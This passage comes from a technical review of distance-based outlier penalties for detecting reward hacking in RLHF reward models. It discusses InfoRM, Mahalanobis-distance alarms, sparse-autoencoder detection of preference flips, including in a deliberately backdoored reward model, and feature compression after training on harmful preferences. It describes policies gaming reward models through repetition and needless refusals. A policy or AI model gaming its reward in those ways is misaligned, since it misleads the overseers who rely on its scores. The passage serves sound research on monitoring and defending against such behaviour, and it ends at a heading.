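In all six collections, Mahalanobis distance predicted errors less well than confidence on every set of familiar images and on every shift that kept the classes the same. It did better on most tests with new classes, where every answer the classifier gives is wrong. Reward models have no equivalent of a new class, so the tests that kept the classes the same are more relevant to them.

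*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tests monitors that discard unsafe predictions. Very good results at outlier detection could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that was best at outlier detection was not the best at catching errors. Removing the training examples that the model got wrong improved the monitors. For a reward model, this suggests building the reference set only from responses that it judges correctly.

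Li and colleagues instead dispute the claim that feature distance reveals where an input came from, and they don't ask whether it predicts mistakes. Some of their evidence looks less damaging when the goal is to catch errors. They took BART, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on SNLI, a second collection with the same three labels. Scores based on the model's uncertainty let through more than 95% of the SNLI examples, about as many as guessing would. But letting an example through is the right decision if BART labels it correctly.

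### Distance and confidence on familiar data

Feature distance can carry some information about errors even when the inputs are familiar. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images of the same kind, of which it misclassified 708. The distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.822, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Softmax confidence did better, at 0.923, and a score combining confidence, entropy and distance reached 0.881. This was a small experiment with one training run, and the distance ignored correlations between features, so a Mahalanobis distance that accounts for them might have done better.

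It is unclear how far these results carry over to reward models. A classifier's distance to its predicted class is large when an image lies between two classes, which is when mistakes are likely. Distance to a single mean over preference data has no such link to mistakes, so it may do worse than the 0.822 suggests. However, softmax confidence, which beat distance in classifiers, is not available for a single response. A reward model gives a confidence only for a pair, through the difference between the two rewards, so the alternatives to a penalty on single responses are weaker than softmax confidence.

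### Predicting a drop in accuracy from distance

Some researchers have asked whether a distance can predict how much a model's accuracy will fall on a whole new dataset, an easier problem than finding the individual errors.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tried this with a dozen kinds of image classifier trained on ImageNet. Their method has three steps:

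1. Measure the distance between the classifier's features on ordinary ImageNet images and on artificially corrupted ones.
2. Fit a line that predicts the loss of accuracy from that distance.
3. Apply the line to natural shifts, such as sketches or video frames, where the method sees no labels.

Predicting no loss of accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points. The best feature distance, which compares the average features of the two sets after a non-linear transformation, reduced the error to 10 points. Another common distance measure, which uses a second classifier to separate the two sets of features, did not significantly improve on 23. But using the original classifier's average confidence as its predicted accuracy gave an error of 9.2 points, and a line fitted to the drop in average confidence gave 5.0.

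The lines gave quite different results on new kinds of artificial corruption. The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features, tied for best with the drop in confidence, at 3.9 points. Distance worked when the test shifts resembled those used to fit the line. All these distances used the classifier's own features, so the study doesn't show whether a general encoder would have done better.

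*To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) comes closest to a direct comparison on text. Elsahar and Gallé trained sentiment classifiers on reviews from 23 domains, such as product categories, and tested each one on the other 22. They did the same with part-of-speech taggers in eight domains. To measure the distance between two domains, they trained another network to tell their texts apart. If its error rate is $E$, the distance is $1 - 2E$, which is 0 when the network can only guess and 1 when it separates the domains perfectly.

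Elsahar and Gallé built two versions of this network. The generic version was trained from scratch on the text itself. The task-adapted version took the last hidden layer of the sentiment or part-of-speech model as its input, so it could use only the information that model had kept. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy drop in percentage points, with the largest error in brackets. For the last column, they began every text with a tag that named its domain and was useless for judging sentiment.

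| Basis of the prediction | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Sentiment, with domain tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop on other domains | 5.20 (12.77) | 1.06 (1.67) | 4.35 (10.79) |
| Generic distance | 2.51 (8.16) | 1.24 (1.70) | 4.35 (10.79) |
| Task-adapted distance | 2.15 (4.64) | 0.89 (0.99) | 4.60 (10.77) |
| Drop in confidence | 2.85 (8.86) | 0.89 (1.75) | 2.88 (5.50) |

Task-trained features predicted error better than generic ones. The average gain on sentiment was small, but the largest error fell by almost half. Elsahar and Gallé attribute this to generic features responding to anything that differs between domains. For instance, the "To:" line in newsgroup posts immediately identifies the source but is irrelevant to most tasks.

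The tags were meant to exploit this weakness, and they made the generic distance useless. More surprisingly, the task-adapted distance failed too. Elsahar and Gallé compared models of different depths and found that shallow ones had kept the tag in their last layer, while deeper ones had partly learned to ignore it. This fits the earlier two-weight calculation, in which training stops the head from using an irrelevant feature but barely removes it from the body. A reward model's last layer may likewise retain formatting or other marks of origin that don't affect the reward.

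This is weak support for using a reward model's own features. The task models were recurrent networks, older and much smaller than today's language models, and the generic distance came from a network trained from scratch instead of a frozen pretrained encoder. The evidence also concerns averages over whole datasets, which may help a developer tell when a reward model has become unreliable on the policy's current output, but a penalty has to pick out individual responses.

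### Learning from labelled errors

Confidence is known to be less reliable under domain shift. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*) trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of those questions and questions from another dataset. The model was overconfident on the new questions. By withholding its least confident answers, it could answer 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 74.9% if it had withheld only wrong answers.

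They then trained a small classifier to predict the model's errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of the classifier's training data came from Wikipedia questions and half from a third dataset not used in the test. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56.1%. Training the classifier on Wikipedia questions alone gave 53.7%, so including errors from one unfamiliar dataset helped it predict errors on another. Adding the third dataset to the question-answering model's training instead gave 51.8%.

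The same idea applies to distances. An ordinary outlier score describes only where familiar texts lie. If a developer also has examples of wrong outputs, the best error score that any function of the features can give is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p(\phi \mid \text{wrong})}{p(\phi \mid \text{right})}.$$

When the features in each group follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of this ratio is, up to a constant, half of $D_{\text{right}}^2 - D_{\text{wrong}}^2$, where each $D$ is a Mahalanobis distance with that group's own mean and covariance. A response scores high if it lies far from the correctly judged responses and close to the misjudged ones. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) applies likelihood ratios to selective classification and reports the best risk-coverage curves of the methods it compares, on the image models CLIP and EVA. The method needs labelled errors, and a policy that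 finds a new way to exploit the reward model will produce errors unlike those in the sample.

### Rejecting everything unfamiliar as a precaution

A developer might reply that when errors are serious, it is safer to reject all new text, because the error rate on it is usually unknown and may be high. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers, supports this concern. Accuracy was lower on novel images, and confident mistakes were much more common.

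Whether it is worth rejecting unfamiliar responses depends on the gap between the error rates on new and familiar text, as well as on the loss from an error. Suppose that withholding a response has a loss of 1 and accepting a misjudged one has a loss of $c$. Rejecting a group of responses is worthwhile if its error rate is above $1/c$. In the 1,000-response example with 12% errors on new text, rejecting the new responses is worthwhile once $c$ exceeds 8.3. But once $c$ exceeds 10, it is also worth rejecting the familiar responses, which have 10% errors. A filter that rejects only new text is therefore the best choice in the narrow range between 8.3 and 10. If new text has 40% errors, the range runs from 2.5 to 10, and the filter makes much more sense. Kamath and colleagues likewise argue that rejecting every outlier would be too conservative for question answering, because models often answer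 a fair share of unfamiliar questions correctly.

A further difficulty in reinforcement learning is that a penalty lowers a response's reward rather than withholding anything, so the policy learns to produce fewer responses like it. Suppose that familiar responses have a true quality of 2 and are scored correctly. Responses in a new style get a reward of 3, which is usually right, but when it is wrong their true quality is 0. They also lie 3 units farther from the reference set. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the extra distance lowers their reward by 1.5 relative to familiar responses, leaving 1.5 against 2, and the policy abandons the new style. At this same distance, if 12% of the new responses are scored wrongly, their average quality is $0.88 \times 3 = 2.64$, and the penalty has stopped the policy from improving. If 40% are scored wrongly, their average quality is 1.8, and the penalty was right.

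The strongest argument for caution is that training moves a policy towards the new responses that earn the highest reward, rather than a random sample of them. These include the ones the reward model overrates most. A 12% error rate measured early in training could rise sharply as the policy concentrates on such responses, so a single low error rate on new text doesn't justify dropping the penalty for good.

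It is usually better to measure the error rate. If a trusted judge checks 50 of the new responses, a 12% error rate produces about 6 errors and a 40% rate about 20, which are easy to tell apart. The developer can then lower or raise $\gamma$ and repeat the check as the policy changes. Leaving unjudged outliers out of the training update is milder than penalising them, but the policy then learns nothing from them.

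Training a model to be cautious about unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on some of them. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain on a large set of outliers, a standard technique called outlier exposure. The classifier got better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on familiar classes photographed or drawn in a different style fell by more than 10%. A reward model trained to be uncertain about everything new might similarly become worse at judging good answers in an unfamiliar style.

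### A fair test for reward models

A direct comparison of encoders for detecting reward errors would hold everything fixed except the encoder.

1. **Responses.** Train one reward model and leave it unchanged. Collect responses to the same prompts from the SFT model and from the policy at several stages of training, and add some from domains that the preference data lacks.
2. **Reference set.** Use one set of familiar responses for all encoders, held out from reward-model training, since the reward model may place its own training examples unusually close together. The set needs well over as many responses as the largest encoder has features.
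3. **Distances.** Compute Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance with the frozen base model, the reward model's last layer, one of its middle layers and a sentence encoder. Set each ridge to the same fraction of that encoder's average feature variance, because a fixed ridge would suppress more of the signal in an encoder with small features.
4. **Errors.** Have a trusted judge compare pairs of responses to the same prompt without seeing the rewards or distances. An error is a pair that the reward model ranks the other way round.
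5. **Curves.** Draw a risk-coverage curve for each encoder, once for all pairs and once each for familiar and new responses.

The separate curves matter because rejecting the new domain can be enough to improve a pooled curve, as in the example with 40% errors. An encoder that also lowers the error rate among familiar responses is detecting something besides novelty. All the encoders are tested on the same errors, so their curves meet at full coverage and differ only because of the ranking. If the test also compared different reward models, such as one with a frozen body and one fully fine-tuned, AUROC would be misleading, because a worse model may make more mistakes that are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for this reason.

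For a pair of responses, the score should be the distance of the one the reward model prefers minus the distance of the other. A penalty changes the ranking when $\gamma$ times this difference exceeds the difference in reward, so the developer can count how many wrong rankings the penalty corrects and how many right ones it reverses. The test should also include the gap between the rewards as a simple baseline. The gap itself is a better score than the probability computed from it. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit rounding turned many high confidences into exactly 1, which lowered a vision transformer's AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859.

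Random mistakes by the judge make every encoder look worse. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 10% of pairs and the judge gives the wrong answer at random on 5%. The reward model then appears to be wrong on 14% of pairs, and about a third of those apparent errors are the judge's mistakes. A distance with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.70. Using several judges per pair reduces the problem. A language model that learned from the same preference data as the reward model would be a poor judge, since it may share the reward model's errors.

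Studies need to control for length, because distances can easily reflect it and reward models may favour longer answers. They can use length alone as an outlier score, or compare responses only within narrow bands of length, such as 200 to 250 tokens. If an encoder's advantage disappears within the bands, it came mostly from length. The encoder's scores could still help find errors, since the reward model may overrate long answers, but a developer could then penalise length directly without running the encoder.

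Trying more options increases the number of judgements needed. A developer needs at least 59 accepted pairs, with no errors among them, to claim with 95% confidence that a single rule fixed in advance accepts at most 5% errors. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and correcting for that many rules raises the minimum to 171. It is therefore best to choose the encoder, layer, $k$ and ridge on one group of prompts and test them on another. At least one kind of shift should appear only in the final test, because Guillory and colleagues' distances did well on artificial shifts like those they had been fitted to but poorly on natural ones.

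## Outliers inside trained reward models

A short round of narrow preference training can move a reward model's last-layer features closer together, while features averaged over the whole response change much less. In a reward model with a deliberately small feature space, many poor responses lie far from familiar ones. None of the experiments behind these findings compares a trained reward model's features with a frozen encoder's on the same reward errors, so the evidence on which encoder to use is indirect.

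### Compression at the scored token

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Dhruv Puri and Nikhil Prakash trained two existing reward models further and measured how the models' features changed. One model derives from Llama 3.1 and the other from Qwen 3. Each has about 8 billion weights and had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The further training used 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, in which Puri and Prakash marked the harmful answer as preferred.

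The test set had 799 new pairs from eight fields, each pair containing a sound and a harmful answer. Before the extra training, neither model ever gave the harmful answer the higher reward. Afterwards, each model did so in at least 87% of pairs.

The reward head scores a response from the features at its last token. For each pair, Puri and Prakash measured the angle between the features of the two answers. They also ran a harmless control, in which both answers in each training pair gave sound medical advice and the politer one counted as preferred. The table gives the angles in degrees at the final layer.

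| Features | Model | Before | After medical | After financial | After politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored token | Llama | 27.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Scored token | Qwen | 31.3 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| Average over the response | Llama | 28.8 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 23.9 |
| Average over the response | Qwen | 17.9 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 13.2 |

Training a model to prefer politeness compressed the scored token's representation about as much as training it to prefer harm, so the harmful content can't be the main cause. The compression also came early. After 10 of 63 training steps, the gap between the two answers' angles to the reward head had shrunk by 70% in the Llama model and 60% in the Qwen model, while both models still scored the sound answers higher.

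The rewards also moved closer together. The feature vectors changed little in length (about 146 in the Llama model and between 129 and 137 in the Qwen model), and the reward head barely changed, so the reward depended almost entirely on the angle between the two. In the original Llama model, sound answers had an average reward of about 30 and harmful ones about $-7$. After the politeness training, the averages were about 0.1 and $-2.9$. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the extra training reduced the spread of the Llama model's rewards by a factor of 3 to 6, but the two harmful versions lost only about 5 percentage points of accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the change.

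### A possible cause of the compression

The training loss included a reward-centring term with a coefficient of 0.01, which may account for much of this. In its common form, the term adds the coefficient times the square of the sum of the two rewards. If two sound medical answers each had a reward of 30, it would add $0.01 \times 60^2 = 36$ to the loss, while the Bradley-Terry part would add around 1. Training would then mostly push all rewards towards zero. Since the head and the length of the features hardly changed, the features would have had to rotate until they were nearly perpendicular to the head, as they did. This is a guess, and repeating the training without the term would test it.

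Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same harmful pairs, and the results suggest that preference labels alone don't cause the compression. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model to make preferred responses more probable, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same Bradley-Terry form, but the implied reward comes from the probabilities of all the words in the response. The angle widened under DPO from 19.0 degrees to more than 50 in the Llama language model, and from 18.9 to about 26 in the Qwen one.

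The starting angles allow a rough comparison that is closer to ordinary reward-model training. Sound and harmful answers were 19.0 degrees apart in the Llama language model and 27.6 degrees apart in the reward model built from it. For Qwen the figures were 18.9 and 31.3. If both angles come from the same token, training on 26 million varied pairs made these answers easier to tell apart, which fits the view that fine-tuning keeps the distinctions its labels reward.

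### Consequences for an outlier score

The angles measure how far apart two answers to the same prompt are, but an outlier score also depends on how spread out the whole reference set is. The reported vector lengths give some idea of that spread, because if all the vectors in a group have about the same length, a longer average vector means they cluster more tightly. In the original Llama model, a typical answer lay about 9 degrees from the average direction of its group (sound or harmful). After the medical training it lay about 2 degrees away. The answers covered eight fields, so differences in topic must have shrunk along with differences in quality. The Qwen model was less consistent. Its typical angle stayed at about 12 or 13 degrees after the medical training but fell to about 7 or 8 after the financial and politeness training.

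If features shrink evenly, Mahalanobis distance doesn't change, as the theory of feature collapse predicts, but this no longer holds once a ridge is added to the covariance matrix. Reducing the angle between two vectors of equal length from 27.6 to 3.6 degrees brings them about 7.7 times closer together, so variance along the affected directions falls by a factor of about 60. A ridge chosen for the original features would then be about 60 times larger relative to that variance.

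The penalty weight $\gamma$ is also affected. Recomputing the mean and covariance keeps the average distance over the reference set roughly the same, so if the rewards are now 3 to 6 times closer together, the same $\gamma$ penalizes outliers 3 to 6 times as heavily relative to the differences between rewards. Developers who regularly update a reward model on small batches of new preferences should recompute the reference statistics and reset $\gamma$ each time.

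Averaging the features over the response would avoid much of the compression, and the same pass through the reward model produces the vectors needed. But the reward head doesn't take the average as input, so distances in the averaged features are less closely linked to the reward.

Puri and Prakash didn't compute any outlier scores. They started from finished reward models, so their experiments can't directly show what happens when a language model first becomes a reward model. Almost every configuration was run only once, on 1,000 model-written pairs. The results show that last-layer features can compress quickly under some training settings, but not that every reward model's features are compressed.

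### Unstable preferences and sparse features

Even when the last layer gives a wrong reward, earlier layers may contain signs of the error. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for such signs in four reward models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The researchers started with answer pairs that a model ranked correctly and used three methods to change the text without changing which answer was better. They kept the cases in which the model's preference flipped.

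- **Paraphrasing.** They found the words with the most influence on the reward and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replace them with near-synonyms, repeating this until the preference flipped.
- **Added phrases.** They appended a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one.
- **Backdoors.** They inserted a trigger word into the prompt. This applied only to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data to react to the trigger.

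To detect the flipped pairs, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ with mostly zero entries:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

Training makes $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ and adds a penalty on the size of $z$, which keeps most entries at zero. The hope is that each entry then stands for one recognisable property of the text. (The researchers used a refinement of this design that decides separately whether an entry is active and how large it is.)

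They took features from layer 12, averaged them over the response, and computed the absolute difference between the two answers in each pair. They then trained a small classifier to tell flipped pairs from unchanged ones, using either the raw or the sparse features. The table gives its AUROC on Anthropic HH, a collection of conversations about harmlessness.

| Reward model | Paraphrase, raw | Paraphrase, sparse | Added phrases, raw | Added phrases, sparse |
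|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.554 | 0.988 | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| Skywork, Qwen 3 4B | 0.590 | 0.988 | 0.856 | 0.990 |
| Beaver 7B | 0.571 | 0.982 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Poisoned model 7B | 0.538 | 0.985 | 0.852 | 0.999 |

The sparse features did far better, especially on paraphrases, where the raw features were barely better than guessing. The researchers say that the autoencoder separates signals that the raw features mix together. The order of averaging may be just as important. At any one token, $z$ is a function of $h$ and can't contain more information than $h$. But the sparse method applies the autoencoder to each token before averaging, while the raw method averages first. If a feature has the value 3 at one token and $-3$ at another, the raw average is 0, but setting negative values to zero first gives an average of 1.5. A classifier given the raw features of every token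 might close some of the gap.

These AUROCs may overstate how well the classifier detects errors, which is what a developer needs to know. All the flipped pairs are errors and all the unchanged pairs are correct, but every flipped pair also contains text that GPT-4o or a template changed, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the change instead of the error. Pairs that the researchers rewrote without flipping the preference would make a better comparison group. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of each kind of change, which an outlier score doesn't have.

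*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tried to repair the rewards, with less impressive results. The researchers trained a correction that adjusts a response's reward based on that response's sparse features. On Anthropic HH, this restored the right order for 81% to 100% of the pairs with added phrases, but only 21% to 65% of the paraphrased pairs. The detector compares two responses, while the correction has to evaluate each one separately, as a penalty in reinforcement learning does. An AUROC of 0.98 on pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a useful penalty on single responses.

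### A reward model with a narrow bottleneck

Miao and colleagues start from the idea that a reward model should discard whatever doesn't help it predict preferences. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a bottleneck of 128 or 256 numbers, where they measure outliers.

1. The language model reads the prompt and response and produces its usual feature vector.
2. An encoder turns that vector into a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each of the $K$ numbers in the bottleneck.
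3. The model draws each number at random from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
4. A small network computes the reward from the $K$ numbers.

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on how far the distributions in step 2 differ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one response the penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2\big).$$

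Training pushes a number that doesn't help to predict preferences towards $\mu_j = 0$ and $s_j = 1$ for every response, where it is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. A number with $\mu_j = 2$ and $s_j = 0.5$ adds about 2.3 before weighting, or 0.23 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best. For a pair of responses, that makes 0.46, which is large compared with the Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction. Training therefore keeps a distinction between responses only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the weighted penalty.

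This feature collapse is deliberate, and it doesn't seem to make the reward worse. On preference pairs like those in training, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model. On RewardBench, which tests other kinds of text and is an earlier version of the benchmark above, it was 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate, depending on the language model.

### From distance to a hacking alarm

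Miao and colleagues measure outliers by Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of bottleneck vectors, computed from the SFT model's responses. They summarise the distances in a statistic called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

1. Compute the squared distance $D^2$ of each of the policy's responses from the SFT responses.
2. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. Use this to find the probability $p$ that an ordinary SFT response would lie at least as far out.
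3. Flag the response if $p$ is below 0.01.
4. Report the share of the policy's responses that the test flags.

A policy identical to the SFT model would have a MOP of about 1%. In training runs with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

The test is more sensitive when $K$ is small. The earlier example was a response that lies 6 standard deviations out in one direction but is otherwise ordinary. With 128 normally distributed features, the cut-off is about 168 and the test flags such a response about 36% of the time. With 4,096 features, the cut-off is about 4,310 and the test flags it about 2.5% of the time.

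Two steps make the reference set look more regular than it is. Real bottleneck vectors are not exactly normally distributed, so Miao and colleagues first discard the SFT responses that lie too far out. This removes some unusual but harmless responses, so policy responses that resemble them are more likely to be flagged. Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping to the vectors that makes hacked responses stand out more as outliers.

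### Which responses lie far out

Miao and colleagues tested whether the outliers were cases of reward hacking. They trained policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) and collected responses to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 then labelled each policy response as hacked if it repeated itself badly, refused a harmless request out of caution, or strayed from the question.

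On all four models and all 15 datasets, the hacked responses were much farther from the SFT responses than the policy's other responses were. But Miao and colleagues show this in plots and don't report an AUROC, so it is hard to say how many hacked responses a given cut-off would catch or how many good ones it would flag.

The labels cover a fixed list of faults, all of which obviously change a response's form or topic. A model that repeats itself or refuses to answer produces text quite unlike the SFT model's, and a sentence encoder might detect that just as well. The list leaves out factual mistakes, which are much harder to see in a response's form. A repetitive response is also evidence of reward hacking only if the reward model overrated it, and the labels don't establish that because GPT-4 judged the responses without seeing their rewards.

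GPT-4 labelled only the policy's responses. SFT models also sometimes repeat themselves and refuse harmless requests. If those responses lie close to the reference mean, the distance reflects drift from the SFT model rather than the fault itself. Labelling some SFT responses would have distinguished drift from the fault. Length may also be a confounder, because policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model, and verbosity is one of the behaviours behind GPT-4's criteria. The plots don't compare hacked and normal responses of similar length.

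The choice of distance mattered a great deal. On one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance put the hacked responses in a separate group. Under straight-line distance they overlapped heavily with the rest, and under cosine distance nearly all responses scored close to zero. One plausible explanation is that the hacked responses differ in directions that hardly vary among SFT responses. This could happen if many of the bottleneck's dimensions are nearly unused. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance likewise detected film-review sentences that nearest-neighbour distance missed.

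### The comparison with a standard reward model

Miao and colleagues ran the same analysis on a standard reward model and found that its outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that the link between outliers and hacking is unique to InfoRM and that their methods apply only to it.

The evidence is thin for such a strong claim. It is a side-by-side plot made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors on a plane by keeping near neighbours close together. Distances between well-separated groups on such a plot mean little, and t-SNE doesn't account for the low-variance directions that matter most for Mahalanobis distance. The paper reports no Mahalanobis distances for the standard model's features.

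The standard model also has far more features than the 128 or 256 in the bottleneck, and the calculation above shows how much the extra features weaken a test, even if both sets contain the same information. Reducing the standard model's features to 128 directions before computing distances would make the comparison fairer. It still wouldn't show whether frozen features do better, because neither the main text's comparisons nor the additional experiments on 15 datasets include a frozen encoder.

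The most useful evidence comes from using InfoRM to monitor a different reward model. Miao and colleagues trained a Llama 2 policy against a standard reward model, computed MOP in InfoRM's bottleneck, and stopped training when MOP rose. On two datasets of general and helpfulness prompts, the resulting policy beat both the one trained to the end and the one trained with a KL penalty. The distance can therefore indicate roughly when a policy starts to get worse, even when another model supplies the rewards. This fits the finding from text classifiers that distance can predict a fall in average accuracy.

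### The penalty and its justification

Miao and colleagues' outlier penalty, information bottleneck latent regularization (IBL), is $\gamma D$, where $D$ is a distance measured in InfoRM's bottleneck. They found that $\gamma = 0.1$ worked best. With 128 features, a typical SFT response has a distance of about 11.3 and a penalty of 1.1, while a response at a distance of 20 has a penalty of 2.0. Only the difference of 0.9 affects which responses the policy learns to prefer.

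They justify the penalty with an argument about worst cases. Suppose that the reward is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the feature vector, and that the preference data determine the weights only approximately. The true weights then lie somewhere in a region around the estimate $\hat w$:

$$(w-\hat w)^\top S\,(w-\hat w) \le B.$$

The matrix $S$ is large in directions that the preference data cover well, so the weights can't be far off there. The lowest reward that any weights in this region give to a response is

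$$\hat w \cdot h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top S^{-1} h}.$$

The second term is a distance from the origin. Replacing $h$ with $h-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average SFT response, and estimating $S$ from the SFT responses turn the term into a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. A policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty then maximises the lowest plausible reward.

The match with the actual method is looser than the "theoretical equivalence" that Miao and colleagues claim. InfoRM computes its reward with a small network rather than a single set of weights. Estimating $S$ from SFT responses also requires the two responses in a preference pair to be independent, but they share many features because they answer the same prompt.

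The derivation also mistakenly uses a separate worst-case set of weights for each response, when it should use a single set for the policy's whole output. Suppose that two responses lie at $+5$ and $-5$ along one feature, with $S = 1$ and $B = 1$. Any error in the weight that lowers one reward raises the other by the same amount, so the average doesn't change, but the penalty still subtracts 5 from each. IBL is therefore more pessimistic than the argument requires, particularly when a policy's responses vary a lot.

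The score $U$ of Zhang, Ton and colleagues has almost the same form. Their method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), also trains the policy against an unfavourable reward within the range that the uncertainty allows. The main difference is that AdvPO uses the last layer of an ordinary reward model, the kind of feature space in which Miao and colleagues found outliers unreliable. As the theory section explains, neither penalty can detect differences in a quality that the reward model's features have lost.

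### Win rates with and without the penalty

To test whether the penalty improves the policy, Miao and colleagues trained policies against InfoRM with and without IBL and had GPT-4 compare their responses, judging each pair in both orders. The table gives the win rate of the policy trained with IBL, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% means no difference.

| Language model | Helpfulness prompts | AlpacaFarm (general prompts) | Harmlessness prompts | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety prompts) |
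|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.0% | 50.5% | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.1% | 53.6% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.7% | 56.6% | 57.6% | 59.1% |

The penalty helped in all 16 comparisons, but the gain was much larger on the two sets of safety prompts. On those prompts, policies trained with InfoRM alone still showed some hacking late in training. On the general and helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone had already removed most of the hacking, so little was left for the penalty to remove.

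By contrast, IBL's advantage over a KL penalty was larger on helpfulness prompts. Against a policy trained with InfoRM and KL, the IBL policy won 67% to 73% of the time on helpfulness prompts and 52% to 53% on harmlessness prompts. KL appears to stop the hacking on safety prompts about as well as IBL does, but it holds back improvements elsewhere. That fits the argument that KL also penalises harmless changes in wording.

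Miao and colleagues also trained on twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which gives a policy fewer chances to hack the reward. IBL's win rate over plain InfoRM then fell to 51% on helpfulness prompts and 54% on harmlessness prompts. The benefit of IBL therefore depends on how much hacking there is to prevent.

Adding IBL also lowered MOP, but this is weak evidence that hacking decreased. The IBL penalty reduces the same distance that MOP is based on, so MOP was almost guaranteed to fall. The win rates are better evidence because GPT-4 judged the responses without using that distance. But GPT-4 also supplied the hacking labels, so any bias it has toward shorter or less cautious answers would affect both results. Human judgements would help rule that out.

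A win rate above 50% shows that the penalty is better than none, but not that InfoRM's features are the right ones to compute it from. A penalty based on a frozen encoder would also discourage repetition and needless refusals, perhaps equally well. Training one more policy for each language model, with the distance computed on the frozen base model's features and $\gamma$ tuned separately, would be enough to find out.

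## Benchmarks of reward uncertainty: the effect of the starting encoder

The InfoRM experiments do not compare a general encoder with one tuned on preferences, but such a comparison exists for a related signal, the uncertainty of each reward. Several research groups estimate this uncertainty and check their estimates against preference labels or ratings. A group at ETH Zurich ran the same methods on generic and reward-tuned encoders, and the reward-tuned ones did better. This is the most direct evidence for fine-tuned features, but the same encoder supplied both the reward and its uncertainty, so a more accurate reward could explain much of the gain.

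### Confidence intervals for rewards

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty. Each takes the feature vector $z$ that a language model computes for a prompt and response, and predicts a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$. These give the interval $[r - \beta u, r + \beta u]$, where $\beta$ is a constant.

| Method | What training changes | Source of the uncertainty |
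|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on a frozen encoder | Spread of the 20 rewards |
| Bayesian linear head | One column of weights on a frozen encoder | Range of weights that fit the preference data |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 LoRA corrections to the encoder, each with its own head | Spread of the 8 rewards |
| DPO with dropout | A language model trained with DPO | Spread of the implied rewards when 20 random masks each switch off part of the final vector |

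A model's ranking of a pair is confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Suppose $\beta = 2$, response A has a reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and response B has a reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.4. The intervals run from 2 to 4 and from 0.2 to 1.8, so the model confidently ranks A higher. If B's uncertainty were 0.6, its interval would reach 2.2 and the ranking would not be confident.

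The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly and confidently, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share that it ranks wrongly and confidently. *RewardUQ* combines them in a ranking score. If $w$ is the share of pairs ranked correctly, the score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w) + \alpha w}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the share of correct rankings that are confident minus the share of wrong rankings that are confident. With $\alpha = 1$, it is CT minus CF. The researchers used $\alpha = 0.2$.

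They trained each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. They chose the training settings using held-out pairs from the smallest dataset. They discarded settings whose predicted probabilities or bounds differed too much from the observed frequencies, then picked the remaining one with the highest ranking score.

### Results by encoder

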